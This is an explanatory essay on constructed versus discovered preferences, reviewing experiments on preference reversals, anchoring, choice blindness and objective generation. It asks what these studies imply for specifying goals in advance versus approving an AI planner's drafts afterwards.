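# Constructed preferences and whether people judge plans better than they can specify them

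## Two ways to direct a planner, and what a constructed preference is

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or making a choice, instead of retrieving it from memory. Psychologists and economists have studied the idea since around 1970. It bears on how to direct a planner, such as an architect, an events organiser or an AI system. The person in charge can state in advance what the plan must achieve, or can wait for a draft and decide whether it goes ahead. Which works better depends partly on how much people know about what they want before they see a draft, and partly on how seeing it affects what they want.

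Suppose the lease on a small clinic is running out, and its manager asks an AI system for a plan to move. She cares about the cost, how many days the clinic will be closed, and how far patients will have to travel. Other things matter to her too, but she hasn't thought of them yet.

She could write down her goals before the system starts work, such as spending no more than a certain sum, closing for three days at most, and staying near a bus route. A specification is a statement of goals, criteria or limits that she makes before seeing any plan. Or she could ask for three finished plans, then pick one or send them all back. Ex post approval ("ex post" means after the fact) is accepting, rejecting or choosing among plans that already exist. In both cases, the AI system is the drafter, which writes the plans, and the manager is the approver, who decides whether a plan goes ahead. The option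 set is the group of plans in front of her at one time. Her objectives are the things she wants the move to achieve. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) defines an objective as a desire that the decision maker wants to achieve by making the decision. An objective that she uses to judge a plan is also a criterion.

Suppose one of the three plans puts the clinic in a building where it would share a waiting room with a dental practice. Privacy in the waiting room was not on her list, but when she reads the plan, she finds that she minds sharing. Much of the disagreement about approval is about what happened to her at that moment.

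### Both methods in use

Software teams already direct AI planners in both ways. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends specification, in which the team writes down requirements, constraints, acceptance criteria and edge cases before the AI generates code and tests. The reason, according to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, is that a short prompt such as "add photo sharing to my app" forces the model to guess at what may be thousands of unstated requirements, and the developer often finds the wrong guesses only deep into the work.

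Engineers can direct a planner by approval using "plan mode" in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In this mode, the agent can read a team's code but cannot edit any file until an engineer accepts its written plan. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* advises the engineer to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which other options Claude decided against. The last question matters a good deal here because it is the only one about options the engineer was not shown.

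In practice the two methods overlap. Anthropic's engineer hands over an approved specification before asking for the plan. In GitHub's process, the developer gives only a high-level description, the coding agent writes the detailed specification, and the developer then checks whether it captures what she wants to build. By the definitions above, most of that "specification" is a draft that the developer approves ex post. Finding out which method a team relies on therefore requires checking who first wrote down the goals, not what the document is called.

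### Two questions for the approver

Someone who approves a draft plan is judging both whether it will work as written, which is a question of fact, and whether she wants what it would bring about, which is a question of preference. *The importance of values in evidence-based medicine* makes the same distinction for doctors. It says that science concerns the world as it is, while values concern the world as it ought to be, and that scientific evidence seldom resolves a disagreement about values.

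One plan for the clinic gives the removal firm a single weekend to move the X-ray machine. Whether the firm can do it depends on the machine, the lift and the crew, not on what the manager wants. Her preferences do matter in deciding whether a lower rent makes up for a shared waiting room. An engineer could tell her how often the two sets of patients would overlap, but not how much she should mind the overlap.

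Psychologists distinguish generation, which is producing an item unaided, from recognition, which is identifying an item as right or relevant when someone shows it to you. Recognition plausibly helps with the preference question. The manager did not generate "privacy", yet she responded to the shared waiting room as soon as she read about it. It is much less clear that recognition helps with the question of fact, because a plan for an impossible weekend looks like a feasible one on the page, and she has probably never moved an X-ray machine.

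There is some evidence for this worry. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with AI agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people could take part at each stage. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution, though in some tasks it made the plan worse. It did not bring their trust into line with whether the outcome was right. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. AI planners have improved a great deal since then, so an approver today should see fewer bad plans, but that does not make her better at recognizing the ones she does see.

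### Three umpires

So approval looks strongest on the preference question. But saying that the manager *recognised* her concern for privacy assumes that the concern was already there. In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler set out the possibilities with a story about three baseball umpires. The first says, "I call them as I see them." The second says, "I call them as they are." The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic opens his review of the field, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), with this story.

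Each umpire stands for an account of value. The first is that values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third is that people commonly construct their values while answering, so there was no settled value to report before the question. Tversky and Thaler thought the third account best fitted the research they had reviewed.

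On the second account, the manager has no reason to wait for drafts, because she knows her values as she knows that six sevens are forty-two and can write them down. The first account leaves room for approval, since a concrete plan might help her gauge her values more accurately than a blank sheet of paper would. The third account complicates approval, because if she had no settled preference before she read about the waiting room, the draft helped cause what she now wants.

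Researchers who hold that people already have underlying preferences, and come to know them through experience or reflection, call these discovered preferences. The economist Charles Plott gave the idea its best-known form in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, restates Plott's hypothesis as the claim that each person has coherent preferences which their decisions may not reveal at first. In this account, people facing an unfamiliar task are subject to various biases, but with enough experience and incentive they make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences.

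The difference between the two kinds of preference can be tested. If the manager's preference existed beforehand, equivalent ways of asking about it should produce the same ranking, a requirement decision theorists call procedure invariance. Weight meets this requirement, because the same stone comes out heavier whether you compare two stones on a balance or weigh each in turn on a scale. Preferences often fail the test, as when people choose one gamble over another but set a higher price on the one they passed over. Preferences are also open to context effects, in which other available options change a person's preference between two options. The manager would show a context effect if she preferred the cheap site to the central one when she saw only those two, but preferred the central one once the drafter added a third.

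Plott could reply that such failures are limited to beginners and disappear with practice. Sugden and his colleagues tested this in the late 1990s and early 2000s by having people repeat the same tasks with real incentives, sometimes in markets. Participants' choices often still violated the standard theory of rational choice. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who founded much of this field with Tversky, also objected that Plott's method assumed rationality was present but hidden whenever behaviour failed to show it, and left psychology to explain only the exceptions.

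None of this means that every preference is constructed. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson goes further. *The Synthesis of Preference* summarizes his argument that researchers have overstated how much people construct preferences, often by using methods that make the effects as likely as possible to appear, and that inherent preferences are common and important. The online experiment in *Preference discovery* (2025) suggests that people can have a preference and never discover it. Participants chose among fictitious goods whose value to them the experimenters had fixed in advance, and they began with only guesses about those values. They learned most of their preferences but not all, and they tried fewer new goods as time went on. Because the experimenters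 supplied the preferences, the result does not show how many preferences people already have outside the experiment.

The manager probably has both kinds of preference. Her dislike of long closures may well be fixed. But she has never had to decide how much extra rent she would pay for a private waiting room, so she would probably work out an answer on the spot. Moving a clinic is also the sort of decision Slovic has in mind, since it is important, complicated, and something most managers do once.

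### The argument for approval

With these terms in hand, the argument for relying on approval is short.

1. People cannot list everything that matters to them in a decision.
2. They recognise much of what they left out when someone shows it to them.
3. So their approval of a plan tracks what matters to them better than their specification does.

The first two premises have direct support. Bond and colleagues found that people left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked as relevant on a list. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), a more recent study on AI shopping assistants, points out that someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that tread depth limits where they can safely walk. Asking such a buyer which tread they prefer achieves nothing. The study sorts product features by what a person needs to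 form a view on them. For some features a question is enough, for others the person must see examples, and for others someone must first explain the technicalities. The manager could name her budget if asked, would need to see a floor plan to judge a layout, and would need a short lesson before she had any view on ventilation.

Saracay and colleagues then asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time when they had asked for examples and 75% of the time when they had asked for an explanation. This partly fits the first two premises, but the researchers counted any written answer as a success, so the figures cannot show whether the examples uncovered a preference or produced one. Although the paper has "construct" in its title, its formal model gives each user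 a fixed target item from the start, and the user becomes aware of more of its features during the conversation, which is discovery in Plott's terms.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the studies of objectives, people read a long, carefully compiled list, but a set of draft plans may be less complete. If all three drafts leave out the refrigerator that keeps the vaccines cold, nothing will remind the manager of it, and she may approve a plan that ruins the stock. She can notice what she thinks a draft gets wrong more easily than what it omits. The conclusion also concerns only her preferences, so her approval doesn't help if the removal firm can't move the X-ray machine in a weekend.

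### The objection

The main objection is that the options shown help to form the preference. The argument depends on approval measuring the manager's values. But if she settled how much she cares about privacy, rent and travel while comparing these three plans, a different three might have led her to weigh them differently and approve a different move just as confidently. Her approval would then depend on both her values and the set of options, which the drafter chose. This can happen without bad intent, because even a drafter with no view about waiting rooms has to choose which plans to show her.

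Doctors faced a version of this problem long before AI systems wrote plans. Slovic recounts a 1991 argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about the model of medicine in which the physician informs and the patient decides. MacLean argued that the usual rationale for this division of labour fails if patients form their preferences while the physician explains and frames the options, because the physician is then helping to construct what the patient wants. He thought physicians should still offer options, but consciously, with more back and forth, and in a way that avoids domination. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply the point to AI systems. They read the research as showing that eliciting a preference also helps form it, so they argue that designers should consider how a system changes people's preferences over time, as well as whether it satisfies them. The paper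 reviews existing research and proposes a framework, but offers no new measurement of how large this influence is.

Asking the manager for her goals also elicits preferences, and can shape them. A form that opens with "maximum budget" makes her think about money first, and an AI system that interviews her before drafting chooses its questions just as it later chooses its plans. If she writes a specification unprompted, it can record what she wanted before the drafter showed her anything. Whether that record deserves more weight than her later judgement is a separate question. Slovic, Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people who design surveys to put a price on nature should work as architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one.

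There are three main views on this problem. The first is to let the drafter write a plan and rely on approval afterwards. The second is to state objectives first and use them to create the options, which the decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls value-focused thinking. The third is to develop goals and options together, as in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), where travellers identify new constraints and preferences from example plans that a system shows them. Supporters of this third view expect criteria drift, in which a judge's criteria change as she sees the things she is judging, and try to make use of it. Supporters of the three views disagree about whether people judge plans better than they produce or specify them, how far the options on offer shape what people want, and whether an approval has authority when the offer helped to form the preference behind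 it.

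## Experiments showing that preferences form during choice

Psychologists first tested whether people have settled preferences by asking them about bets. Bets suit this test because each can be described with a few numbers, and because researchers can ask about them in two obvious ways. They can ask people which bet they would rather play, or how much each bet is worth to them.

### Preference reversals

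In 1968, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute noticed that people who choose between bets attend mostly to the odds, while people who put a price on a bet attend mostly to the sums of money. It should therefore be possible to build two bets such that the same person chooses one and puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the idea with pairs like this one:

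- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of 12 such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

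In six pairs that had no bets in common, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. This is inconsistent, because anyone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. The opposite mismatch, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The paper gives results for these six pairs and notes that the other six came out almost the same.

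Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the mismatches between choices and prices. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet in a share *p* of cases, the same share in both tasks, and misreport at random, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The proportions of the four possible pairs of answers then determine *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. The value was 0.27 or more in all three of their experiments, so random error does not fit the data. At 0.25, the nearest possible value, the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common, but in the first experiment the predicted kind made up 42.5% of answers and the contrary kind 3.1%.

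The conditions of the third experiment favored consistent answers. The 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, answered each question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. The payment rule also gave them an incentive to name exactly what each bet was worth to them. Six students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had seen a version of the pair above with winnings in points. He chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550.

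Those answers could cost him money. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him trade it for the safe bet he prefers, and then buy the safe bet from him for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Decision theorists call someone in this position a money pump. When the researchers explained the inconsistency to 11 of the students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after seeing the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt.

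Lichtenstein and Slovic traced the reversals to how people arrive at a price. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the $16 and adjusts downwards for the poor odds and the possible loss, but usually not far enough. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. One student said that his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something." A manager's assessment of a plan could also change if she first sees it alone and then beside two others.

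Students playing for small sums in a laboratory may not try very hard, so the experiment in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) took place on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who bet their own money. The 44 people who finished a game included seven casino dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. Players chose the safe bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they then put a higher price on the long shot. Most players picked five-cent chips, so the stakes were modest, but a few won or lost around $80.

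The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, to address the objection that players overpriced long shots because they enjoyed gambling and didn't want to sell. Players with that motive would hold on to bad bets too. Instead, players who had chosen the losing long shot over the losing safe bet would pay more to get rid of the long shot 76% of the time.

Preference reversals were a bigger problem for economists than for psychologists, because economic theories assume that people have a preference order and act on it. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 objections to the psychologists' experiments and possible flaws in them, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists. They ran their own version with stronger incentives, an option to say "I don't care", and economists in charge. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*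 (1979) describes these experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but participants still reversed their preferences. Other economists then raised the stakes further, and in one study put the cash on the desk in front of the participant. Slovic recounts that reversals became somewhat less frequent in that study but remained common.

### How a reversal breaks procedure invariance

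Take the student who chose the safe bet but priced it at 400 points against 550 for the long shot. Procedure invariance requires that a price and a choice reveal the same ranking. If it holds, he is indifferent between the safe bet and 400 points, and between the long shot and 550. Writing ≻ for "prefers" and ~ for "is indifferent between", his answers amount to this:

400 points ~ safe bet ≻ long shot ~ 550 points ≻ 400 points

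He would then prefer 400 points to 550, and 550 to 400. So either his preferences really are circular, or his price for a bet does not match what he would choose.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to distinguish reversals caused by circular preferences from those caused by failures of procedure invariance. They offered people a sum between the prices they had put on the two bets, such as 500 points, and asked them to choose between it and each bet. A student who priced the long shot at 550 points but takes the 500 points instead has overpriced it. If he takes the long shot over the 500 points, and the 500 points over the safe bet, his choices form a circle, because he had already chosen the safe bet over the long shot. Slovic reports that only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing the long shot accounted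 for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

Preference reversals also occur without gambling. In the same research, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later payment. When the bets paid in cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This fits the idea that asking for an answer in dollars draws attention to other dollar amounts.

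In a related experiment, people chose between two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% picked that one. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied which programme each would have chosen, and only 4% of these inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives. People seem to give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose than when they state an exchange rate between attributes.

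The manager states an exchange rate when she writes "I would pay up to $500 a month more for a private waiting room," but makes a choice when she approves one of three plans. This evidence suggests that her specification could conflict with her approval even if she gave both carefully and no drafter tried to influence her.

She may still have an underlying preference. Tversky and Thaler's first umpire, who believes that values exist but people report them imperfectly, could attribute the gambling results to a fault in the pricing method. Lichtenstein and Slovic leaned toward this view in 1972, when they wrote that people's shortcuts can do an injustice to an "underlying system of values." By 1995 Slovic was arguing that no such system exists for complex decisions. Reversals show that at least one way of asking people about their preferences fails. To show that people had no preference to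 report, researchers would need to create one out of something irrelevant.

### Prices built on arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first wrote down whether they would buy each item for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A chance device determined whether a student could actually buy one of the products and on what terms.

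In one experiment, students whose social security digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The digits had no bearing on the keyboard's value but acted as an anchor, a number that pulls an estimate towards itself. The students still ranked the products sensibly, and almost all of them valued the keyboard above a trackball and a better wine above an ordinary one. The researchers call this combination coherent arbitrariness. A person's first price in a new area is partly arbitrary, but later prices stay consistent with it, so the whole set looks as though it came from stable tastes.

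A shopper may be unsure how good a keyboard is, so the next experiments used something people could judge completely. Participants heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. One group then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Next, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both asked for more when the tone was longer. The gap between the groups did not narrow over nine rounds of pricing, even though participants heard the tone whenever their price was accepted.

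The effect of arbitrary anchors persisted in an auction. People in small groups bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Bids within each group converged, but towards that group's own arbitrary level. People who had started from a $1 anchor earned 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents for those who had started from 10 cents. In another experiment, participants saw three anchors in turn, and the first affected their final price more than the last did.

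These results have held up unevenly. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Fabio Tufano and his co-authors published a replication of the noise experiment in the *American Economic Review* and also found a smaller effect, according to the Nottingham School of Economics. The difference between high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original. But Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculated that the replication was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizable one, because its margin of error reached 0.64. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports that anchoring replicates very well when people estimate facts but inconsistently when they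 value products.

So we shouldn't expect a random number to triple what the manager offers for a waiting room. A more cautious conclusion is that people rank things more reliably than they price them. The gambling studies also support this, since overpricing caused most of the reversals. The manager probably knows that she would prefer a private waiting room to a shared one, but her estimate of the rent she would give up for it is much less reliable.

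### Reasons that move towards the winner

A plan has more attributes than a bet or a tone, and they conflict. Dan Simon, a law professor who also works in psychology, and his colleagues have studied how people get from mixed considerations to a confident decision. They describe it as constraint satisfaction, a process in which the parts of a decision adjust to one another until they fit together. The attributes lead the person to favour an option, and favouring it changes how the person sees the attributes. If the manager starts leaning towards the central site, the bus route begins to seem more important and the shared waiting room less of a nuisance, which makes her lean further.

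Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate features of jobs, such as a cubicle or a short commute, before they knew of any job offer. The students then chose between job offers from two imaginary department stores. Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, with low pay and little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $1,400 a year more and gave longer holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The students rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

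By the time participants chose a job, they saw its good features as better and its drawbacks as milder than they had at first, and they saw the other job's features less favorably. The importance they gave to the areas where the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to about 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8. Earlier studies by the same group found that most of this change happens before the decision, so people aren't just justifying a choice they have already made.

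A week later, the ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to where they began. With 82 students and a second pair of jobs, the researchers checked within 15 minutes. Three of the four groups of choosers were already back at their starting point, all but the group that had taken the better-paid job with the cubicle. Importance ratings recovered less evenly. After a week, those for the areas where the chosen job was worse had risen only from 4.6 to 4.75, and the gap between its strong and weak areas closed mainly because the strong ones had lost importance.

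This evidence for construction is limited. Students mostly chose the job that their earlier ratings already favoured, and Simon and colleagues conclude that the process amplifies preferences without overturning them. The jobs were also imaginary, so the students never had to live with their choice. The timing is still a problem for ex post approval, because if the manager signs when the winning plan looks its best, she may think less of it soon afterwards. The researchers suggest that this change may be why people sometimes regret purchases and pay too much for warranties.

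They also expect some shifts to last, particularly when the features are new to the person or she keeps returning to the decision. Both are true of the clinic, since she has never weighed up a shared waiting room before and will walk through it every morning.

### Swapped choices

In Petter Johansson and Lars Hall's best-known experiment, people chose between two faces and then explained their choice, but on some trials the experimenters had secretly swapped the faces. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of those trials. On the rest, many gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. People notice more often when the subject matters to them. In a later study of moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

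In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to comparisons of AI responses, which AI companies use to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu hired 50 people online to read 20 exchanges each and pick the better of two replies for each one. For four of the exchanges, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. They could not see the two replies side by side. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

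One exchange was about why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant picked the reply that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

A missed swap reveals little about how the person made the original choice, because that choice came before the swap. Someone might have had a good reason for preferring the Venus reply and forgotten it a few seconds later, or might have suspected a glitch and said nothing. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person wrote that the reply was not the one they had selected, so complaints about its quality did not count. Some participants gave reasons that matched the reply they had actually chosen, which suggests that they remembered something. About 40% showed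 some sign of awareness, including nine people who described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any swap.

Many of the preferences were probably also weak. The participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. People are unlikely to have a firm preference between two short replies that seem equally good. The manager would surely notice if the approved plan put her clinic in a different town, but she might well not notice if a revised draft changed the old site's closing dates and described the new ones as her choice.

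The swaps show that the reasons someone gives for a choice are poor evidence of what produced it. An approver's written explanation could be sincere and fluent and still describe a plan she did not choose. The swaps are evidence of constructed preferences only when combined with a further finding, which Wu cites from Johansson, Hall and others. People who accepted a swapped face went on to favour it in later choices, and people whose political answers the experimenters had reversed shifted their voting intentions. Believing they had chosen something seems to have made them like it more.

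### The case for settled preferences

Plott never accepted that results like these rule out underlying preferences. He tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, but his later discovered preference hypothesis explains them as mistakes people make when they are new to a task.

Some later evidence supports him. According to Slovic, two sets of experiments in the 1990s finally eliminated preference reversals, in markets where participants made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Collins and James (2015) say one of these, by Cox and Grether, reduced the reversals. Either way, reversals became less common under these conditions, so they are not a fixed feature of the mind.

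But people can become consistent without discovering a preference they already had. A market that fines people for contradicting themselves gives them a reason to stop, whether or not they had a preference to begin with. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person could be perfectly consistent just by remembering earlier choices and sticking to them. In their auction, bids in each group settled on a stable price that began as an arbitrary number, which is how such consistency might look from outside. Contrary to the market results, violations often survived practice in Sugden's experiments. The evidence against Plott's hypothesis is therefore strongest against its general form, in which practice always brings out the preference.

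Simonson's objection to the methods is harder to dismiss, because the researchers clearly designed these experiments to make construction visible. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave both bets in a pair the same average payoff, but gave one better odds and the other a bigger prize. The two job offers were about equally attractive. In the keyboard study, however, almost everyone agreed on which wine was better, which is what one would expect if people have inherent preferences about wine. The experiments therefore cover close calls well, but they don't show how many decisions are close calls.

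Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think people construct preferences when they are new to something, and that these preferences become more stable with experience. Their example is a couple buying their first baby stroller. New parents can't say whether a heavy stroller is good because it is steady or bad because it is hard to push, while someone who has owned one knows what to avoid.

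To see which kind of experience helps, the researchers had 84 students learn about unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness, length and the payment for listening. One group only read descriptions, and another also heard the sounds. A third made easy choices between two identical sounds, one of which paid more. A fourth made hard choices, such as between a louder sound with better pay and a quieter one with worse pay. Everyone then made 45 choices and rated the sounds, and the researchers counted how often a choice contradicted the ratings.

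The students who had faced hard choices became consistent fastest, although the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups. They also felt the least sure of their preferences. Students who had practised on easy choices felt the most sure and were less consistent. In a second experiment, some people chose between two products, such as two microwaves, while others only read about them. Those who had chosen could afterwards say slightly more precisely how much each feature mattered to them.

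The manager approving a plan might form steadier preferences by comparing several plans that pose real trade-offs than by reading just one. But her confidence is not a reliable sign that she has formed them. If a drafter set one good plan beside two obviously worse ones, the manager would feel certain without learning anything about what she is willing to give up.

### When construction is strongest, and what that means for novel plans

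People seem most likely to construct their preferences when the options are unfamiliar, when their objectives conflict, and when they get no useful feedback. Someone approving a new plan often faces all three conditions.

When an option is unfamiliar, people have no existing preference to retrieve. The tones in Ariely's experiments had no market price, and participants had never sold their listening time before. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. The manager has paid rent for years and knows what it is to be short of money, but she has no such history with a shared waiting room. An inventive drafter makes this problem worse because her past experience covers less of a more original plan.

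Conflict between objectives leaves the ranking of options open. If one site is cheaper, closer and more private than the others, someone choosing a site will pick it however the question is asked. If the cheap site is far from the bus route, her answer depends on how much extra rent she would accept for less travel, and the experiments found people's judgments least stable on such trade-offs. Good drafters remove the plans that are worse in every way before she sees them, so the plans left tend to involve these trade-offs.

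Feedback makes preferences more consistent only if it is the right kind. Hearing the tone repeatedly did not remove the anchor's effect, and the casino players stayed inconsistent even though they saw the roulette wheel decide the bets they chose. Preference reversals faded in markets where inconsistent choices lost people money over many rounds. A manager moves a clinic perhaps once in her career. She will learn how the plan she approved works out, but not the two she rejected, so she has little chance to learn whether she weighed the three well.

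## The case for approval: people recognise objectives they fail to list

The case for approval concerns objectives that people don't think of when they write a specification, whereas the experiments on constructed preferences mostly test how people weigh things they already have in mind. A manager who can't say what a private waiting room is worth in rent will still give it some weight. But if she leaves privacy out of her specification, an AI system that drafts plans to fit the specification may give it none, and could trade it away for a saving of ten dollars a month. Asking her to approve plans can therefore work better than relying on her list, even if her judgments don't measure her values exactly, as long as she notices enough of what the list omits.

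The strength of this case depends on how many objectives people omit and how much those objectives matter to them, both of which Bond and colleagues measured.

### What the students left out

In the first of their three studies, full-time MBA students from eight universities imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They had all faced this decision recently, so they should have known it well. On the next page, they ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of 28, which included "availability of electives" and "geographic location". Each objective they had written down had a letter, and they put that letter beside any ticked item that meant the same thing. A ticked item with no letter was one the student had recognised but not generated.

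The 62 students who filled in the forms correctly wrote down 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6. They had generated 6.0 of the ticked items themselves and only recognised the other 7.6. (The figure of 6.0 is lower than 7.4 mainly because some of their own objectives matched nothing on the master list.)

When students ranked their ten most important objectives, an average of four were ones they had recognised but failed to list. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and one in ten had missed their most important objective.

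Lack of effort does not seem to explain why the students left objectives out. If it did, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most items afterwards, but the data showed no such pattern. The third study tested effort more directly, with students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, advice to consult other people, and a reminder partway through, but they did no better.

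| | Business school, full-time students | Business school, executive students | Summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Generated beforehand | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed one of their own top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |

These figures probably overstate how well the students did, because the students matched the lists generously and the researchers accepted every match. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as "helps me make good networking contacts".

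Keeney had seen something similar in 1995, when he interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate Technology was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. He spent about an hour with each executive, asking about objectives for customers, shareholders, employees and society, and afterwards sent the executives their own lists to correct and extend. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

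When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it described what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence of recognition than the student studies, because the managers endorsed the list as a group instead of ticking items one by one. A manager might have gone along with a colleague's objective without sharing it.

### Did the list create the objectives?

A sceptic could argue that the master list gave students objectives they didn't have before. A student who reads "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers" may think for the first time that this would be nice, and tick it. Students in all three studies also ticked about half of whatever was on the list, so a longer list might well have produced more apparent omissions.

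About five days after ticking the list, students in the internship study rated the importance of each item they had ticked, from 1 to 9. As checks, the researchers added two objectives to the ratings. One was a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned. It scored 2.9. The other was a baseline objective, improving one's communication skills, which was on the master list but which only five students had ticked. It scored 4.7. The objectives that students had only recognised averaged 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had generated.

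The bogus item shows that students did not give high marks to everything they saw in print, but it was easy to mark down because interns rarely mentor anyone. The baseline item is more informative because it shows how highly people rate a sensible objective that most of them had seen and passed over. Students rated the objectives they recognised two points above that baseline, so their ticks did reflect what they considered important.

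But people can be selective even when they form preferences on the spot. A student might like the idea of meeting senior managers and not care about mentoring, although she had considered neither before seeing the list. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that students held the objective before they saw the list. They could check, for example, whether students who recognised "geographic location" but hadn't listed it had applied mostly to schools near home.

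A third check was the delay in the executive study, where students ranked their top ten objectives about a week after picking them. By then they were less likely to remember which objectives were their own ideas, so pride should have had less effect on the ranking. Recognised objectives still ranked almost as high as self-generated ones, with an average rank of 5.8 against 5.1, and 35% of the students had failed to generate the objective they now ranked first. The delay also makes it less likely that the ranking reflected a passing enthusiasm, since in the job-offer experiments by Simon and colleagues the appeal of each feature had returned to its starting level within a week. However, the delay doesn't rule out a lasting preference that formed while the students were ticking objectives, especially as they ranked only items they had already picked.

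The best answer to the sceptic comes from a follow-up in which people found missing objectives before they saw any list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 MBA students write down their objectives for an internship. They produced 6.4 on average. The researchers then gave different groups different prompts:

- **A request to review the list and add anything missing.** Four-fifths of this group added nothing, and the average was 0.55 new objectives.
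- **A warning, followed by the same kind of request.** These students read that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more. They added 2.8.
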